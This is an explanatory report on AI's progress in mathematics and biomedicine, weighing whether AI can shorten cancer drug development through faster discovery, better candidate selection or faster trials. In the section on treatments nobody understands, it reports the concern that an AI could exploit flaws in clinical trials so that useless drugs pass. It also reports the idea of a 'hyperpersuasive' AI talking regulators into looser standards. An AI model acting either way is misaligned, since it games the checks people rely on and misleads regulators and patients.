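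Terence Tao guessed 2050 as the date for a proof 35 days before one was announced. He assumed that AI companies were already trying everything they had on the hypothesis, and that a proof would require both a new kind of AI and new mathematics, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Nick Bostrom had imagined a machine that turned the whole solar system into a computer to work on the hypothesis.

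A few people's predictions were closer. Matt Schwartz won $200 from Daniel Litt on an even-odds bet, made in December 2024, that the hypothesis would be proved by the end of 2026. In July 2026 a Twitter user called Myk wrote a story in which it is proved on November 21, the day the Lean organisations certified the actual proof. With so many people making predictions, somebody was likely to get the date nearly right by luck.

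Forecasters could have gone wrong by underestimating how fast models would improve, or by overestimating how hard the problem was. The second mistake was easy to make in October, when the best known boundary for the zeros was 7/8 and refinements were moving it in the fourth decimal place. Many mathematicians also believed that a proof would need a new theory. Tao had allowed in March that someone might instead find a new connection between distant areas of mathematics. The proof, as understood so far, fits that better, since much of the code is established mathematics and the argument links primes to elliptic curves. Maynard thinks it's too early to say how much of it is new theory.

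### P versus NP

Now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved, P versus NP is perhaps the most famous open problem. The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. For instance, a completed sudoku is easy to check, but nobody knows a fast way to solve very large ones. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are harder to solve than to check.

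After Alpöge's announcement, prediction market odds of a resolution before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent. The odds of a verified solution within the next 37 days were 16 percent, which Mowshowitz considered too high. The problem was still open on December 3.

Complexity theorists disagree about how close a proof of P ≠ NP is. Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog on November 25, after a run of AI results in the field, that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever," that a proof was not far off. Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), also believes that P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it. He stands by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

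The lack of a visible approach is weaker evidence than it used to be, because hardly anyone saw one for the Riemann hypothesis in October either. But Alpöge and Claude could start from Stepanov's proof of a similar statement. P versus NP may now have a comparable starting point, since Quanta Magazine reported in December 2026 on proofs of the VP versus VNP conjecture, an algebraic version of the same question. Going from a solved analogue to the original can still take a long time, and for the Riemann hypothesis it took more than eighty years.

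## What stands between a good idea and a cure for cancer?

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis took about a day to confirm after its release. Turning a promising idea for a cancer drug into an approved treatment takes a company roughly twelve years, and about 95% of cancer drugs that enter human trials never win approval. More capable AI could shorten development or raise the approval rate, and these would have very different effects on how many new treatments patients get.

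### Why cancers resist treatment

A cancer cell is one of the patient's own cells, with mutations that let it keep dividing. Antibiotics can attack parts of a bacterium that human cells don't have, but nearly everything in a tumour also exists in healthy tissue. Chemotherapy mostly kills dividing cells, so it also damages bone marrow and the lining of the gut.

In CAR-T therapy, doctors reprogramme a patient's immune cells to attack a marker on the surface of the cancer cells. It has cured some people with leukaemia. The treatment also kills healthy B cells, a type of immune cell, because they carry the same marker, but people can live without them. A similar treatment for lung or liver cancer needs a marker that the healthy organ lacks, because people can't live without those organs.

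Mutations differ between patients and between the cells of a single tumour, which pick up new mutations as they divide. Suppose a tumour has a billion cells, about a cubic centimetre, and one cell in a million happens to resist a drug. The drug kills all the others and the scan looks clear, but a thousand resistant cells remain. If they double every two months, the tumour is back to a billion cells after 20 doublings, a little over three years, and the same drug no longer works.

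Two drugs at once can work much better than one. If resistance to each arises independently in one cell in a million, only one cell in a trillion resists both, and a tumour of a billion cells has about a 0.1 percent chance of containing such a cell. Doctors now cure most childhood leukaemias with combinations of several drugs. But someone with advanced cancer may carry a trillion cancer cells, so one that resists both drugs probably already exists. A single mutation can also defeat several drugs, for instance by helping the cell pump them out. Adding a third or fourth drug helps only if the patient can tolerate them all.

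### What would count as a cure

About 70 percent of people diagnosed with cancer in the United States now survive at least five years, after allowing for deaths from other causes. In the mid-1970s it was about half. The figure is around 98 percent for prostate cancer and 13 percent for pancreatic cancer.

Five-year survival can rise without anyone living longer. If doctors find a man's cancer at 67 and he dies of it at 70, he counts as a death within five years. If screening had found it at 63 and he had still died at 70, he would count as a survivor. Death rates across the whole population avoid this problem.

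In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay on what powerful AI could do for the world, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei says he thinks AI could cut both cancer deaths and new cases by 95 percent or more, though some rare and difficult cancers might persist. A reduction that large seems a fair definition of curing cancer, since it doesn't require one treatment that works on every cancer.

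The essay says cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades, which would eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. At that rate, the death rate falls by 87 percent in a century and by 95 percent in about 148 years. For it to fall by 95 percent in ten years, it would have to drop by 26 percent every year. Part of the past decline came from people giving up smoking, which better drugs can't repeat.

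Successes in cancer medicine are usually much smaller than a cure. etnet's *談癌色變尋靈丹，AI真是「藥神」？* reports on a phase 3 trial of a personalised vaccine from Moderna and Merck, for people whose melanoma had been completely removed by surgery. Adding the vaccine to Merck's drug Keytruda lowered the risk of relapse or death by 42 percent compared with Keytruda alone. If 40 in 100 patients would relapse or die over some period on Keytruda alone, about 25 would with the vaccine added. Investors had hoped for more, and Moderna's shares fell 17.5 percent.

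### From a target to an approved drug

Researchers start by choosing a target, usually a protein that the cancer depends on. They look for a molecule that acts on it, adjust the molecule until it works well in the body, and test it on cells and animals. This takes perhaps four years.

Human trials come next. Phase 1 gives the drug to a few dozen patients to find a dose they can tolerate. Phase 2 usually tests it on one or two hundred, to see whether it appears to work. Phase 3 assigns hundreds or thousands of patients at random to the new drug or the best current treatment, and compares how they do. If the results are good, the company applies for approval, and the regulator takes up to about a year to decide. The industry group BIO analysed drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 and found that 49 percent of cancer drugs got from phase 1 to phase 2, 25 percent of those got to phase 3, and 48 percent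 of those got as far as an application. Regulators approved 92 percent of the applications. Multiplying these rates gives a cancer drug entering phase 1 about a 5 percent chance of approval.

Cancer drugs have a lower success rate than the average drug. *How AI Is (and Isn't) Rewriting the Life of a Drug*, by the investment bank William Blair, puts the average at about 10 percent and the cost per approved drug at more than 2 billion dollars. Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about medical policy, estimates in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026) that trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars. Cost estimates like these generally include spending on drugs that failed.

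The cost of developing a drug has also long been rising, and it doubles roughly every nine years according to an OpenAI paper on biomedical research. People in the industry call this trend Eroom's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards, because Moore's law is associated with computer chips getting cheaper at a similarly steady rate.

### Faster discovery or better choices

Suppose AI speeds up only the discovery stage. If that stage takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

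$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

When discovery takes 4 years out of 12, f is one third. Making discovery ten times faster speeds up the whole process 1.43 times, and making it instant speeds it up only 1.5 times, from 12 years to 8. If companies start the same number of projects each year as before, instant discovery makes each drug arrive four years sooner but doesn't increase the number of drugs per year. The speed matters most when researchers have to learn from one drug before they can design the next, because an 8-year process would allow three rounds in 24 years instead of two.

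If AI did not change the timetable but chose better drugs to test, so that 25 in 100 won approval instead of 5, the same number of drugs entering trials would produce five times as many treatments. The table shows one way this could happen. The middle column uses the BIO rates, and the last column assumes that 75, 50 and 70 percent of drugs succeed in the three phases respectively and that regulators approve 95 percent of applications.

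| Stage | Now | With better choices |
|---|---|---|
| Enter phase 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Enter phase 2 | 49 | 75 |
| Enter phase 3 | 12 | 38 |
| Apply for approval | 6 | 26 |
| Win approval | 5 | 25 |

If a company chose better drugs but tested just as many, the number of phase 3 trials would triple, because fewer drugs would drop out early. Phase 3 trials are the largest and most expensive, so the cost per approved drug would fall by less than a factor of five. The company could instead save money by testing 20 drugs rather than 100 and still expect 5 approvals.

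In this example, choosing better drugs matters far more than discovering them faster. But a company can choose well only if the available evidence distinguishes good drugs from bad ones. So the dispute over AI and cancer depends largely on how much existing evidence a more capable model could still use, and how quickly it could get more.

### Amodei's case for intelligence

Amodei argues that we should ask how much being smarter helps with a particular task, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. The idea comes from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so more pilots won't help much if it has run out of planes. He lists five things that could limit a very intelligent AI: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, rules and other human constraints, and the laws of physics. Most of these apply to biology. For example, cells take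 days or weeks to grow, and measurements of them are noisy.

Amodei still expects large gains because much of biology's progress comes from a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, that give researchers new ways to measure or change living things. Examples include genome sequencing, CRISPR gene editing and CAR-T. The same few scientists often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. People had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took about another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks that if AI made ten such discoveries a year instead of one, it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

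I find the CRISPR example persuasive evidence that important ideas can go unnoticed in existing knowledge, but weaker evidence about speed. Scientists showed in 2012 that CRISPR could work as a programmable editing tool, and regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment in late 2023. At that pace, even with ten such discoveries a year, each would take more than a decade to reach patients. The repeated success of a few scientists might also partly reflect their money, equipment and staff.

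Amodei's answer is that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so a company needs a huge study to show that it does anything. A standard formula supports this. Let h be the death rate on the new drug divided by the rate on the old treatment. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference, a trial with two equal groups needs about

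$$d = \frac{42}{(\ln h)^2}$$

deaths before researchers can analyse it.

| Reduction in the death rate | Deaths needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 3,800 |
| 20% | about 840 |
| 50% | about 90 |

A trial of a drug that halves the death rate therefore needs to record about a ninth as many deaths as a trial of one that cuts it by a fifth. Amodei mentions that regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months, and thinks a very good drug could be approved in about a year.

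But the comparison with COVID makes cancer look easier than it is. Researchers could test the vaccines quickly because people in the trials were catching the virus within weeks, but someone treated for early breast cancer may relapse ten years later. If a new drug works very well, deaths also come more slowly, and measuring five-year survival takes at least five years.

In September 2026 Amodei predicted on X that cures for most human diseases could come within five to ten years or so, and admitted that the idea might sound crazy, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint. If trials and approval keep taking eight years, a drug must enter trials by late 2028 to arrive within ten. The forecast therefore requires much shorter trials, or a very large number of good drugs very soon. DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Amodei conceded that saying AI will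 cure cancer sounds like a cliché and that most people find it deceptive.

### The case that trials are the bottleneck

Teslo thinks Amodei's side pays too little attention to clinical trials and regulation, and compares the problem to housing. People have known how to build good homes for decades, but homes keep getting more expensive because politics limits construction. If scientific ability were the main limit in medicine, better tools should have made drugs cheaper to develop, but development costs have risen, a trend known as Eroom's law.

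Teslo also describes treatments that work but don't reach enough people. The company Adaptimmune brought two treatments for rare cancers to market but is struggling to survive because they cost so much to develop. Doctors saved an infant known as baby KJ with a gene-editing therapy made for that one child, but they can't easily do the same for the next, partly because regulation makes manufacturing expensive. This is a problem for Amodei's hope of fitting treatment to the genome of each patient's cancer, because nobody can run a phase 3 trial on a drug for one person. The melanoma vaccine may offer a way around the problem, since Moderna and Merck tested a method for making personalised vaccines rather than one fixed product.

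China is Teslo's best evidence that faster trials would help. A decade ago, big Western drug companies licensed no drugs from Chinese firms, and now those firms account for more than half of their licensing deals. China's biotech industry also changed in other ways over those years, so faster trials may not explain the whole increase.

If clinical trials stay as slow as they are, AI may mostly add to the queue of drugs waiting to be tested. *Uneven Frontiers*, a newsletter from the investment firm a16z, reports that the number of drug candidates roughly doubled over the past decade while approvals stayed at around 50 a year, and concludes that trials are the bottleneck. But the figures could also mean that the average candidate got worse, in which case companies need better judgement about which ones to test. If a model is good at ranking candidates, having more of them can help, because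 a company with 1,000 to choose from can test the best 100.

Eroom's law is similarly ambiguous. Teslo notes that the decline it describes seems to have eased in the last decade, partly because genetics helped companies predict which drugs would work in people. That looks like a benefit of better knowledge. But companies also moved towards cancer and rare diseases, where regulators often ask for less evidence, and that shift supports Teslo's argument.

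### The case that biology is the bottleneck

Drug company leaders tend to see human biology as a bigger obstacle than regulation. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, told the Wall Street Journal that Vertex had used about 50 AI companies to search its data on 10,000 compounds, and that none had produced a working drug. Leiden called a tech leader's claim that AI would cure 90 percent of human disease in seven years "complete BS". Pascal Soriot, who runs AstraZeneca, said that disease and biology are complicated. George Yancopoulos, chief scientist at Regeneron, doesn't expect AI to cut development from 15 years to five.

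These people know drug development far better than most AI researchers do, but Leiden's example doesn't show much about future models. Perhaps none of the 10,000 compounds could have become a good drug, in which case no amount of intelligence would have found one there. And Amodei's essay imagines a "virtual biologist" that invents methods and directs new experiments, through robots or by telling people what to do, rather than software that searches a company's old data.

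Even that biologist would have to wait for results. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that cells take time to divide, mice take time to breed, and people can take a lifetime to get sick. Running many experiments in parallel saves time, except when each one depends on the result of the last.

The drug companies' case is strongest on safety and on predicting what a molecule will do inside a person. Alex Devereson of the consulting firm McKinsey told the Journal that safety problems cause about a quarter of failures in the middle and late stages of development, often because a drug affects something other than its target. Current models are poor at predicting these problems. Suppose a future model prevented every safety failure in phases 2 and 3, and each rescued drug passed the phase it would otherwise have failed. At the BIO rates for cancer, approvals would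 rise from 5 in 100 to about 12. Getting to 25 would also require knowing much more reliably which drugs will work.

AI's successes so far may make biology look easier than it is. In Dattani and Trefethen's podcast *Will AI solve medicine?*, Saloni Dattani reads from a blog post by Claus Wilke. He recalls that papers in the 2000s made problems such as protein docking (how two proteins fit together) seem solved, yet researchers were still working on them twenty years later. Wilke thinks people mostly applied AI where data were plentiful and success was likely. DeepTech reports that of 950 AI medical devices the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised, 723 were for radiology, where images are already digital and many questions have clear answers.

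Mathematics also has plenty of data because so much of its research literature is digital, as Tao notes in *Math 2.0* (2026), the slides for a lecture at Caltech. For many questions about cancer, nobody has collected the data yet.

### Could AI fix the trials too?

Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* correctly warns that a better molecule doesn't make the institutions that test it more efficient. But AI that is good enough could improve the trials too, so the strict division between discovery and trials may not last.

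Choosing the right patients is probably the best opportunity. Suppose a drug halves the death rate in one patient in five and does nothing for the rest. In a trial of everyone, the death rate falls by only about 10 percent, and the formula requires around 3,800 deaths. If researchers can identify the patients who will benefit and test only them, they need about 90 deaths. They would have to screen five times as many people as they enrol, but the trial could still be far smaller. A drug that would have failed in a trial of everyone might also win approval. A more capable model could help a lot in finding the trait that separates those patients, provided someone has measured it.

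AI can also help with routine work. AstraZeneca has signed an agreement with Oracle to make recruiting patients easier. According to DeepTech, the FDA has received more than 500 drug submissions since 2016 that used AI for tasks such as choosing doses and analysing trial results.

Better endpoints would save even more time. An endpoint is the outcome a trial measures. Instead of waiting for deaths, researchers can check whether a tumour shrinks or whether its DNA disappears from the blood. The FDA already approves some cancer drugs early on evidence like this. But tumours can shrink without patients living longer, so researchers first have to show that an endpoint predicts survival. A model could search the records of old trials for better endpoints. These may not predict survival for a new type of drug, though, and researchers would have to follow patients for years to find out.

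Someone from an AI lab told Teslo at a dinner that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive", apparently as an answer to the problem of regulation. Teslo wasn't convinced. Patients would gain if an AI persuaded officials to drop paperwork that protects nobody, but if it persuaded them to accept weaker evidence, they might approve more drugs without curing more people. Suppose 100 drugs reach their final test and 20 of them work. If the test passes those 20 and 2.5 percent of the other 80, officials approve two useless drugs. If a looser test passes those 20 and 20 percent of the other 80, they approve 16 useless drugs, almost half of all the drugs approved.

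Amodei also says that intelligence could gradually get around today's limits by improving the trial system or developing laboratory tests that make some human trials unnecessary. This seems plausible to me over decades. Within five to ten years, though, most of those changes would have to pass through the slow system they are meant to replace. Teslo is right that people can start working on the regulations now, without waiting for a better model.

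### Would patients take a cure that nobody understands?

Suppose an AI finds a cancer treatment that passes its trials, but no human knows how. According to 文婷's *陶哲轩：数学2.0时代已至* (2026), Tao asked in his October lecture whether you would want at least one cancer expert to understand the treatment before it is injected into you. If no expert does, you might at least want a mathematician to understand the reasoning behind the model that found it. Tao hopes AI will support human understanding in mathematics, in addition to its role in real-world applications.

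The oncologist Vinay Prasad replied that the question showed a "deep ignorance about cancer medicine". He pointed out that doctors already use drugs they don't fully understand. Doctors still debate how docetaxel works in prostate cancer, and nobody knows exactly how the anaesthetic sevoflurane puts people to sleep. A positive phase 3 trial would be enough for doctors and patients. Many patients want drugs with much less evidence, such as promising results in five people.

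Prasad is surely right about most patients, but not "every cancer patient on Earth", since some people refuse even well-understood treatments. Cancer is easier than mathematics in this respect, because a patient mainly wants to live, while mathematicians worried that AI proofs would leave them without understanding.

Tao may have meant a different danger. According to etnet, he warned that powerful AI, combined with a lack of human understanding, could exploit weaknesses in clinical trials or mathematical models, letting a treatment pass without working. In a second post, Prasad agrees that this could happen but says it doesn't take AI, because people already design trials that make poor drugs look good. He thinks most patients would accept the risk.

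That doesn't settle whether AI would make the problem worse. If a system searches thousands of drugs and trial designs only for those most likely to pass, it will also find ones that pass because of flaws in the test. Proof checkers such as Lean offer limited protection, because they could confirm that a prediction follows from a model's equations but not that the equations describe a human body.

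Understanding a drug also helps doctors use it. By Prasad's own account, no theory fully explains why ibrutinib works in some cancers and not others, so researchers have to test it on patients with one cancer after another.

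## Has biomedical research improved as AI models became more capable?

While AI models went from school competition problems to the Riemann hypothesis, drug development as a whole barely changed. Clinical trial success rates held steady in 2025, and developing a drug took as long as it had at any time in the past decade, according to figures from the health data company IQVIA summarised in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026). But new medicines take a long time to develop, so AI could already have improved the earlier stages without affecting these figures.

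### Tests with known answers

On some biology tests, models overtook human experts fairly early. The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting in laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8 percent of the questions right, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions from their own specialities. o3 is now far behind the best models. OpenAI has since released GPT-Rosalind, which Hiner, editor of the newsletter The Deep View, calls the first life sciences model built for laboratory work.

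Scores like these can't show whether progress in biology has kept up with progress in mathematics. The virology questions and most FrontierMath problems could be marked only because someone already knew the answers, and models now do better than most specialists in both subjects on such questions. The big change of 2026 came on mathematical problems that nobody had solved, and it was easy to see because Lean can check a new proof within hours. A new answer to an open question in biology is little evidence of progress until someone tests it.

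*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical subjects will speed up first for this reason, and that other sciences will follow as they find quicker ways to check results. Data also seem to matter. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), AI's clearest breakthroughs have come in areas that already had well-organised data, such as protein structures, more than in the fields with the most sophisticated mathematical models.

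### Ideas that people tested in the laboratory

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that propose hypotheses, criticise and rank them, and suggest experiments. In an early test, it worked on a question about how genes move between bacteria and help antibiotic resistance spread. Researchers at Imperial College London had already found the answer but hadn't published it. Co-Scientist reached the same conclusion, according to Human Progress' *Google builds AI co-scientist tool to speed up research*.

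This was a good way to test the system because the experiments were already done and the answer wasn't online. But the question was easier than it sounds. Much of the evidence had been published in separate papers, some by the Imperial group, so Co-Scientist may mainly have combined existing findings. That is still useful, and it resembles the interpolation that Cunningham described. But the group had also chosen a question it knew had an interesting answer, and choosing the question is a large part of research.

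Robin, an AI system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. It proposed ripasudil, an eye drug that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. People ran the experiments on retinal cells in a dish, and Robin analysed the results and suggested what to try next. The drug helped the cells clear away debris, which they do poorly in this disease. Nobody knows yet whether it would save patients' sight.

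Chemistry World's *Could AI research assistants speed up scientific discovery?* gives finding new uses for old drugs as its main example of how Co-Scientist and Robin might help. This is a sensible task for such systems because doctors already know a lot about an old drug's safety, so a company can skip some of the early work. This kind of discovery is only modestly novel, though, since ripasudil already existed and the biology that made it a plausible candidate was known.

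Nature published papers on both systems in 2026. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that each did in hours the reading and analysis that would take a team weeks or months. If two years of experiments follow, a team that saves two months finishes about 8 percent sooner.

Later announcements were bolder. In September, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had used Claude to discover a potential successor to CRISPR, according to Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. If it works, this would matter more than any single drug, because Amodei's case for rapid progress depends on a handful of discoveries that give all biologists a new tool. Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* also cites apparent progress with Claude toward treating food allergies, and OpenAI's possible treatment for neurodegenerative disease. Noahpinion expects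 AI to bring a golden age of science, but calls the current examples "very minor, preliminary efforts".

A list of successes also leaves out the ideas that failed, so it can't show whether newer models' ideas succeed more often. In mathematics, OpenAI said it posed about 4,000 problems to get 372 families of results. A laboratory could produce a comparable figure for biology by asking an older and a newer model the same hundred questions and testing every answer, without telling the testers which model each came from. That would take a lot of bench time, much of it on bad ideas, which is presumably why such tests are rare.

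### More ideas than anyone can test

Scientists already have more hypotheses than they can test, and AI seems to be adding to the backlog. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) studied 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk.

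Seven hours is roughly a sixth of a working week, which is a big saving for a new tool. But the scientists estimated the savings themselves, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Many of the researchers behind the study also work for Google, which sells AI. The result on backlogs is harder to attribute to enthusiasm because it is unfavorable to the product. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helped less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

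A longer backlog of ideas is only worth having if something can rank them. Suppose a laboratory can test 50 hypotheses a year and 5 percent of its ideas are right. If it picks at random, it finds two or three good ones a year, whether it has 100 ideas or 1,000. If a model can sort the 1,000 well enough that 15 percent of the top 50 are right, the laboratory finds seven or eight. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests that, for now, experienced scientists should help rank ideas, because they know things about laboratory work that nobody has written down. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the checking of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

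AI may also help with the paperwork of trials, but one careful test found only a small benefit. Research staff read 355 charts of patients with lung or colorectal cancer to judge who was eligible for a trial. With help from a language model, they were right 76.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.1 percent without it. They were hardly any faster, taking 37.4 minutes per chart instead of 37.8, according to Heffernan in *AI is finding drugs faster*. The test would be worth repeating with a newer model, since reading charts is close to what language models do best.

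### The best case for an AI-chosen target

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is the most informative AI drug so far because AI chose both the molecule and the target. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs until the patient can't breathe properly. Insilico's software picked a protein called TNIK, which one of the trial's lead investigators says nobody had linked to fibrosis before. Other software then designed a molecule to block it.

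In the phase 2a trial, 71 patients in China received one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The difference is promising because the disease normally only gets worse. But each group had only about 18 people, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety, with lung capacity as a secondary measure.

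Insilico gave the first phase 3 patient the drug in September 2026. The trial will follow about 320 people for a year and should have its main results in late 2029. If it succeeds, it will be good evidence that software can find a drug target that people had missed. This is much harder to show than software's ability to design a molecule.

Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for safety testing. Its 22 candidates from 2021 to 2024 took 12 to 18 months each, and the company estimates that traditional methods take two and a half to four years. Saving about two years would cut a twelve-year process to ten.

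### A better molecule for a known target

Zasocitinib is further along but is weaker evidence about AI. It is a psoriasis pill that blocks a protein called TYK2. In two phase 3 trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on a placebo. Its owner, Takeda, has tested it on nearly 3,000 patients. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

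Researchers already knew that blocking TYK2 helps with psoriasis, and Bristol Myers Squibb sells Sotyktu, a pill that blocks it. The company Nimbus found another TYK2 blocker, zasocitinib, by using physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reports that zasocitinib beat Sotyktu in a direct comparison in June. So computation seems to have helped produce a better molecule for a target that people had chosen.

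Whether that makes it an AI drug is partly subjective. Peter Tummino, who runs research at Nimbus, said "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use" for the compound, which the company identified in 2020. Some headlines will probably use the term if the FDA approves the drug.

### AI and cancer drugs

By early November 2026, the FDA hadn't approved any drug from a company built around AI, according to a Wall Street Journal story in Mint. AIAIAI.FYI still listed no approved AI-discovered drug on November 18. But both statements depend on definitions, because a cancer drug approved on September 23 comes close to being an exception.

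That drug is lirafugratinib, for bile duct cancer in which part of the FGFR2 gene has joined another gene or been rearranged in some other way. Relay Therapeutics discovered it with a platform that combines computing and laboratory experiments. Relay Therapeutics (2026) calls it the platform's first approved medicine, and the company has said elsewhere that the platform's machine learning models learn from each round of design. Lirafugratinib may be the first AI-designed drug to win US approval if any substantial use of machine learning qualifies, but it probably doesn't count if AI has to do most of the design.

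The FDA (2026) based its decision on a trial of 116 patients who all received the drug. Tumours shrank in 46 percent of them, and half of those responses lasted more than 11.8 months, according to Elevar Therapeutics (2026), which sells the drug. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how much longer the drug helps patients live. The drug is good news for people with few other options, but it is far from a cure. Only a minority of the roughly 8,000 Americans diagnosed with bile duct cancer each year have the mutation it targets.

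Another Relay drug, zovegalisib, shows how computing can help with one of the basic difficulties of treating cancer, which is that tumour proteins are very similar to healthy ones. Many breast cancers have a mutation in a protein called PI3Kα. Older drugs block both the healthy and mutated forms, and the side effects force many patients to reduce their dose or stop treatment. Relay worked out the protein's full structure, then ran long simulations of how its atoms move. It found that the mutated protein moves into somewhat different shapes, and used that difference to design a drug that mostly leaves the healthy form alone.

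Relay Therapeutics reported that half of patients who had already had a lot of treatment went at least 11.1 months before their cancer grew or they died. A phase 3 trial should finish enrolling in mid-2027. This work required a new measurement of the protein and a simulation accurate enough to build on it, but not a model that reasons like a mathematician.

Other AI-linked cancer drugs are at a much earlier stage. Heffernan lists results that the companies themselves reported:

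| Drug | Company | Cancer | Patients who responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISM6331 | Insilico | Mesothelioma | 2 of 5 at the highest dose reported |
| IAM1363 | Iambic | Cancers involving HER2 | 19 of 53 at higher doses |
| REC-1245 | Recursion | Endometrial | 2 confirmed responses |

With two of five patients responding, the true response rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. Some drugs have also failed. Recursion dropped a cancer drug after it shrank few tumours, and Schrödinger stopped developing a leukaemia drug that may have contributed to two deaths.

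AI also helped design the personalised vaccine from Moderna and Merck that made melanoma less likely to return. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) explains that the companies use AI to choose which features of each patient's tumour the vaccine should target. This is probably the most impressive cancer result involving AI, but the trial tested the vaccine as a whole, so we can't tell how much the AI's choices added to the benefit.

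### How often AI drugs succeed

Individual drugs can be picked to support either view, so several groups have counted outcomes across many drugs. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, well above the industry's usual rate. The result got a lot of attention, but *Redefining drug discovery* notes that it came from 21 successes among 24 molecules. With so few molecules, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68 to 97 percent.

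Heffernan reports that a newer analysis in the journal Cancer Treatment Reviews found 129 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials by March 2026. More than half were for cancer. The table's last column multiplies the two rates to estimate the share of drugs that would get through both phases.

| | Passed phase 1 | Passed phase 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drugs, Jayatunga and colleagues | about 88% | about 40% | 35% |
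| AI-enabled drugs, to March 2026 | 77.8% | 19.5% | 15% |
| All drugs | 52% | 29% | 15% |
| Cancer drugs | 49% | 25% | 12% |

By the newer count, AI-enabled drugs got through both phase 1 and phase 2 about as often as other drugs, but the ones that failed tended to fail later. If that's right, the outcome is slightly worse for a company than the similar success rates suggest, because phase 2 trials cost more than phase 1 trials. The figures for AI drugs are still uncertain, and the comparison is rough because it mixes cancer with other diseases.

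Roland's figures are more encouraging. Over the latest three years, 75 percent of small companies' AI-enabled drugs passed phase 1, a much higher rate than for similar companies' other drugs, and they did no worse in phase 2. If the phase 1 rate rises from 52 to 75 percent and the phase 2 rate stays at 29 percent, then 22 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 will reach phase 3 instead of 15. That would be a real gain, but the evidence again comes from a small group of drugs. The consulting firm Oliver Wyman found that 45 percent of AI-enabled programmes got past phase 2, but about half of its 46 programmes were still running, so the figure could easily change.

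Each count also depends on what its makers call an AI drug. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that companies use the label for anything from minor help finding the first molecule to designing the whole drug. Much of the information in the 2024 count came from the companies, which have an incentive to announce successes and not report failures.

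### Good molecules, ordinary biology

The counts differ on phase 2, but the three that cover both phases find that AI drugs compare better with other drugs in phase 1 than in phase 2. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives a plausible explanation. Phase 1 mainly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether it is safe and stays in the body long enough, while phase 2 mainly tests whether acting on the target helps the patient. AI has become good at designing molecules with the properties that phase 1 tests, but a molecule that works perfectly can still fail in phase 2 because the target was wrong.

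*AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Exscientia, for example, stopped developing a cancer drug against a target called A2A after a competitor's results suggested that blocking it didn't help much. Designing a better molecule to block A2A would not have solved this problem.

The good results in phase 1 might not be due to AI either. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes an objection from Andreas Bender and colleagues that most AI companies work on targets and types of molecule that researchers already understand. Such drugs are less likely to cause unexpected safety problems in phase 1, whether or not AI designed them. Ruling this out would require comparing AI drugs with other drugs aimed at equally familiar targets.

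Bender also led a 2026 paper in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery that called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". One of its co-authors, David Shaywitz, explains the argument in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). The group modelled the effect of AI improving the speed, cost or success rate of each stage of drug development by the same amount, and found that a higher success rate around phase 2 helped most. Yet much AI work goes into finding molecules at the start of the process, because that is where the data are.

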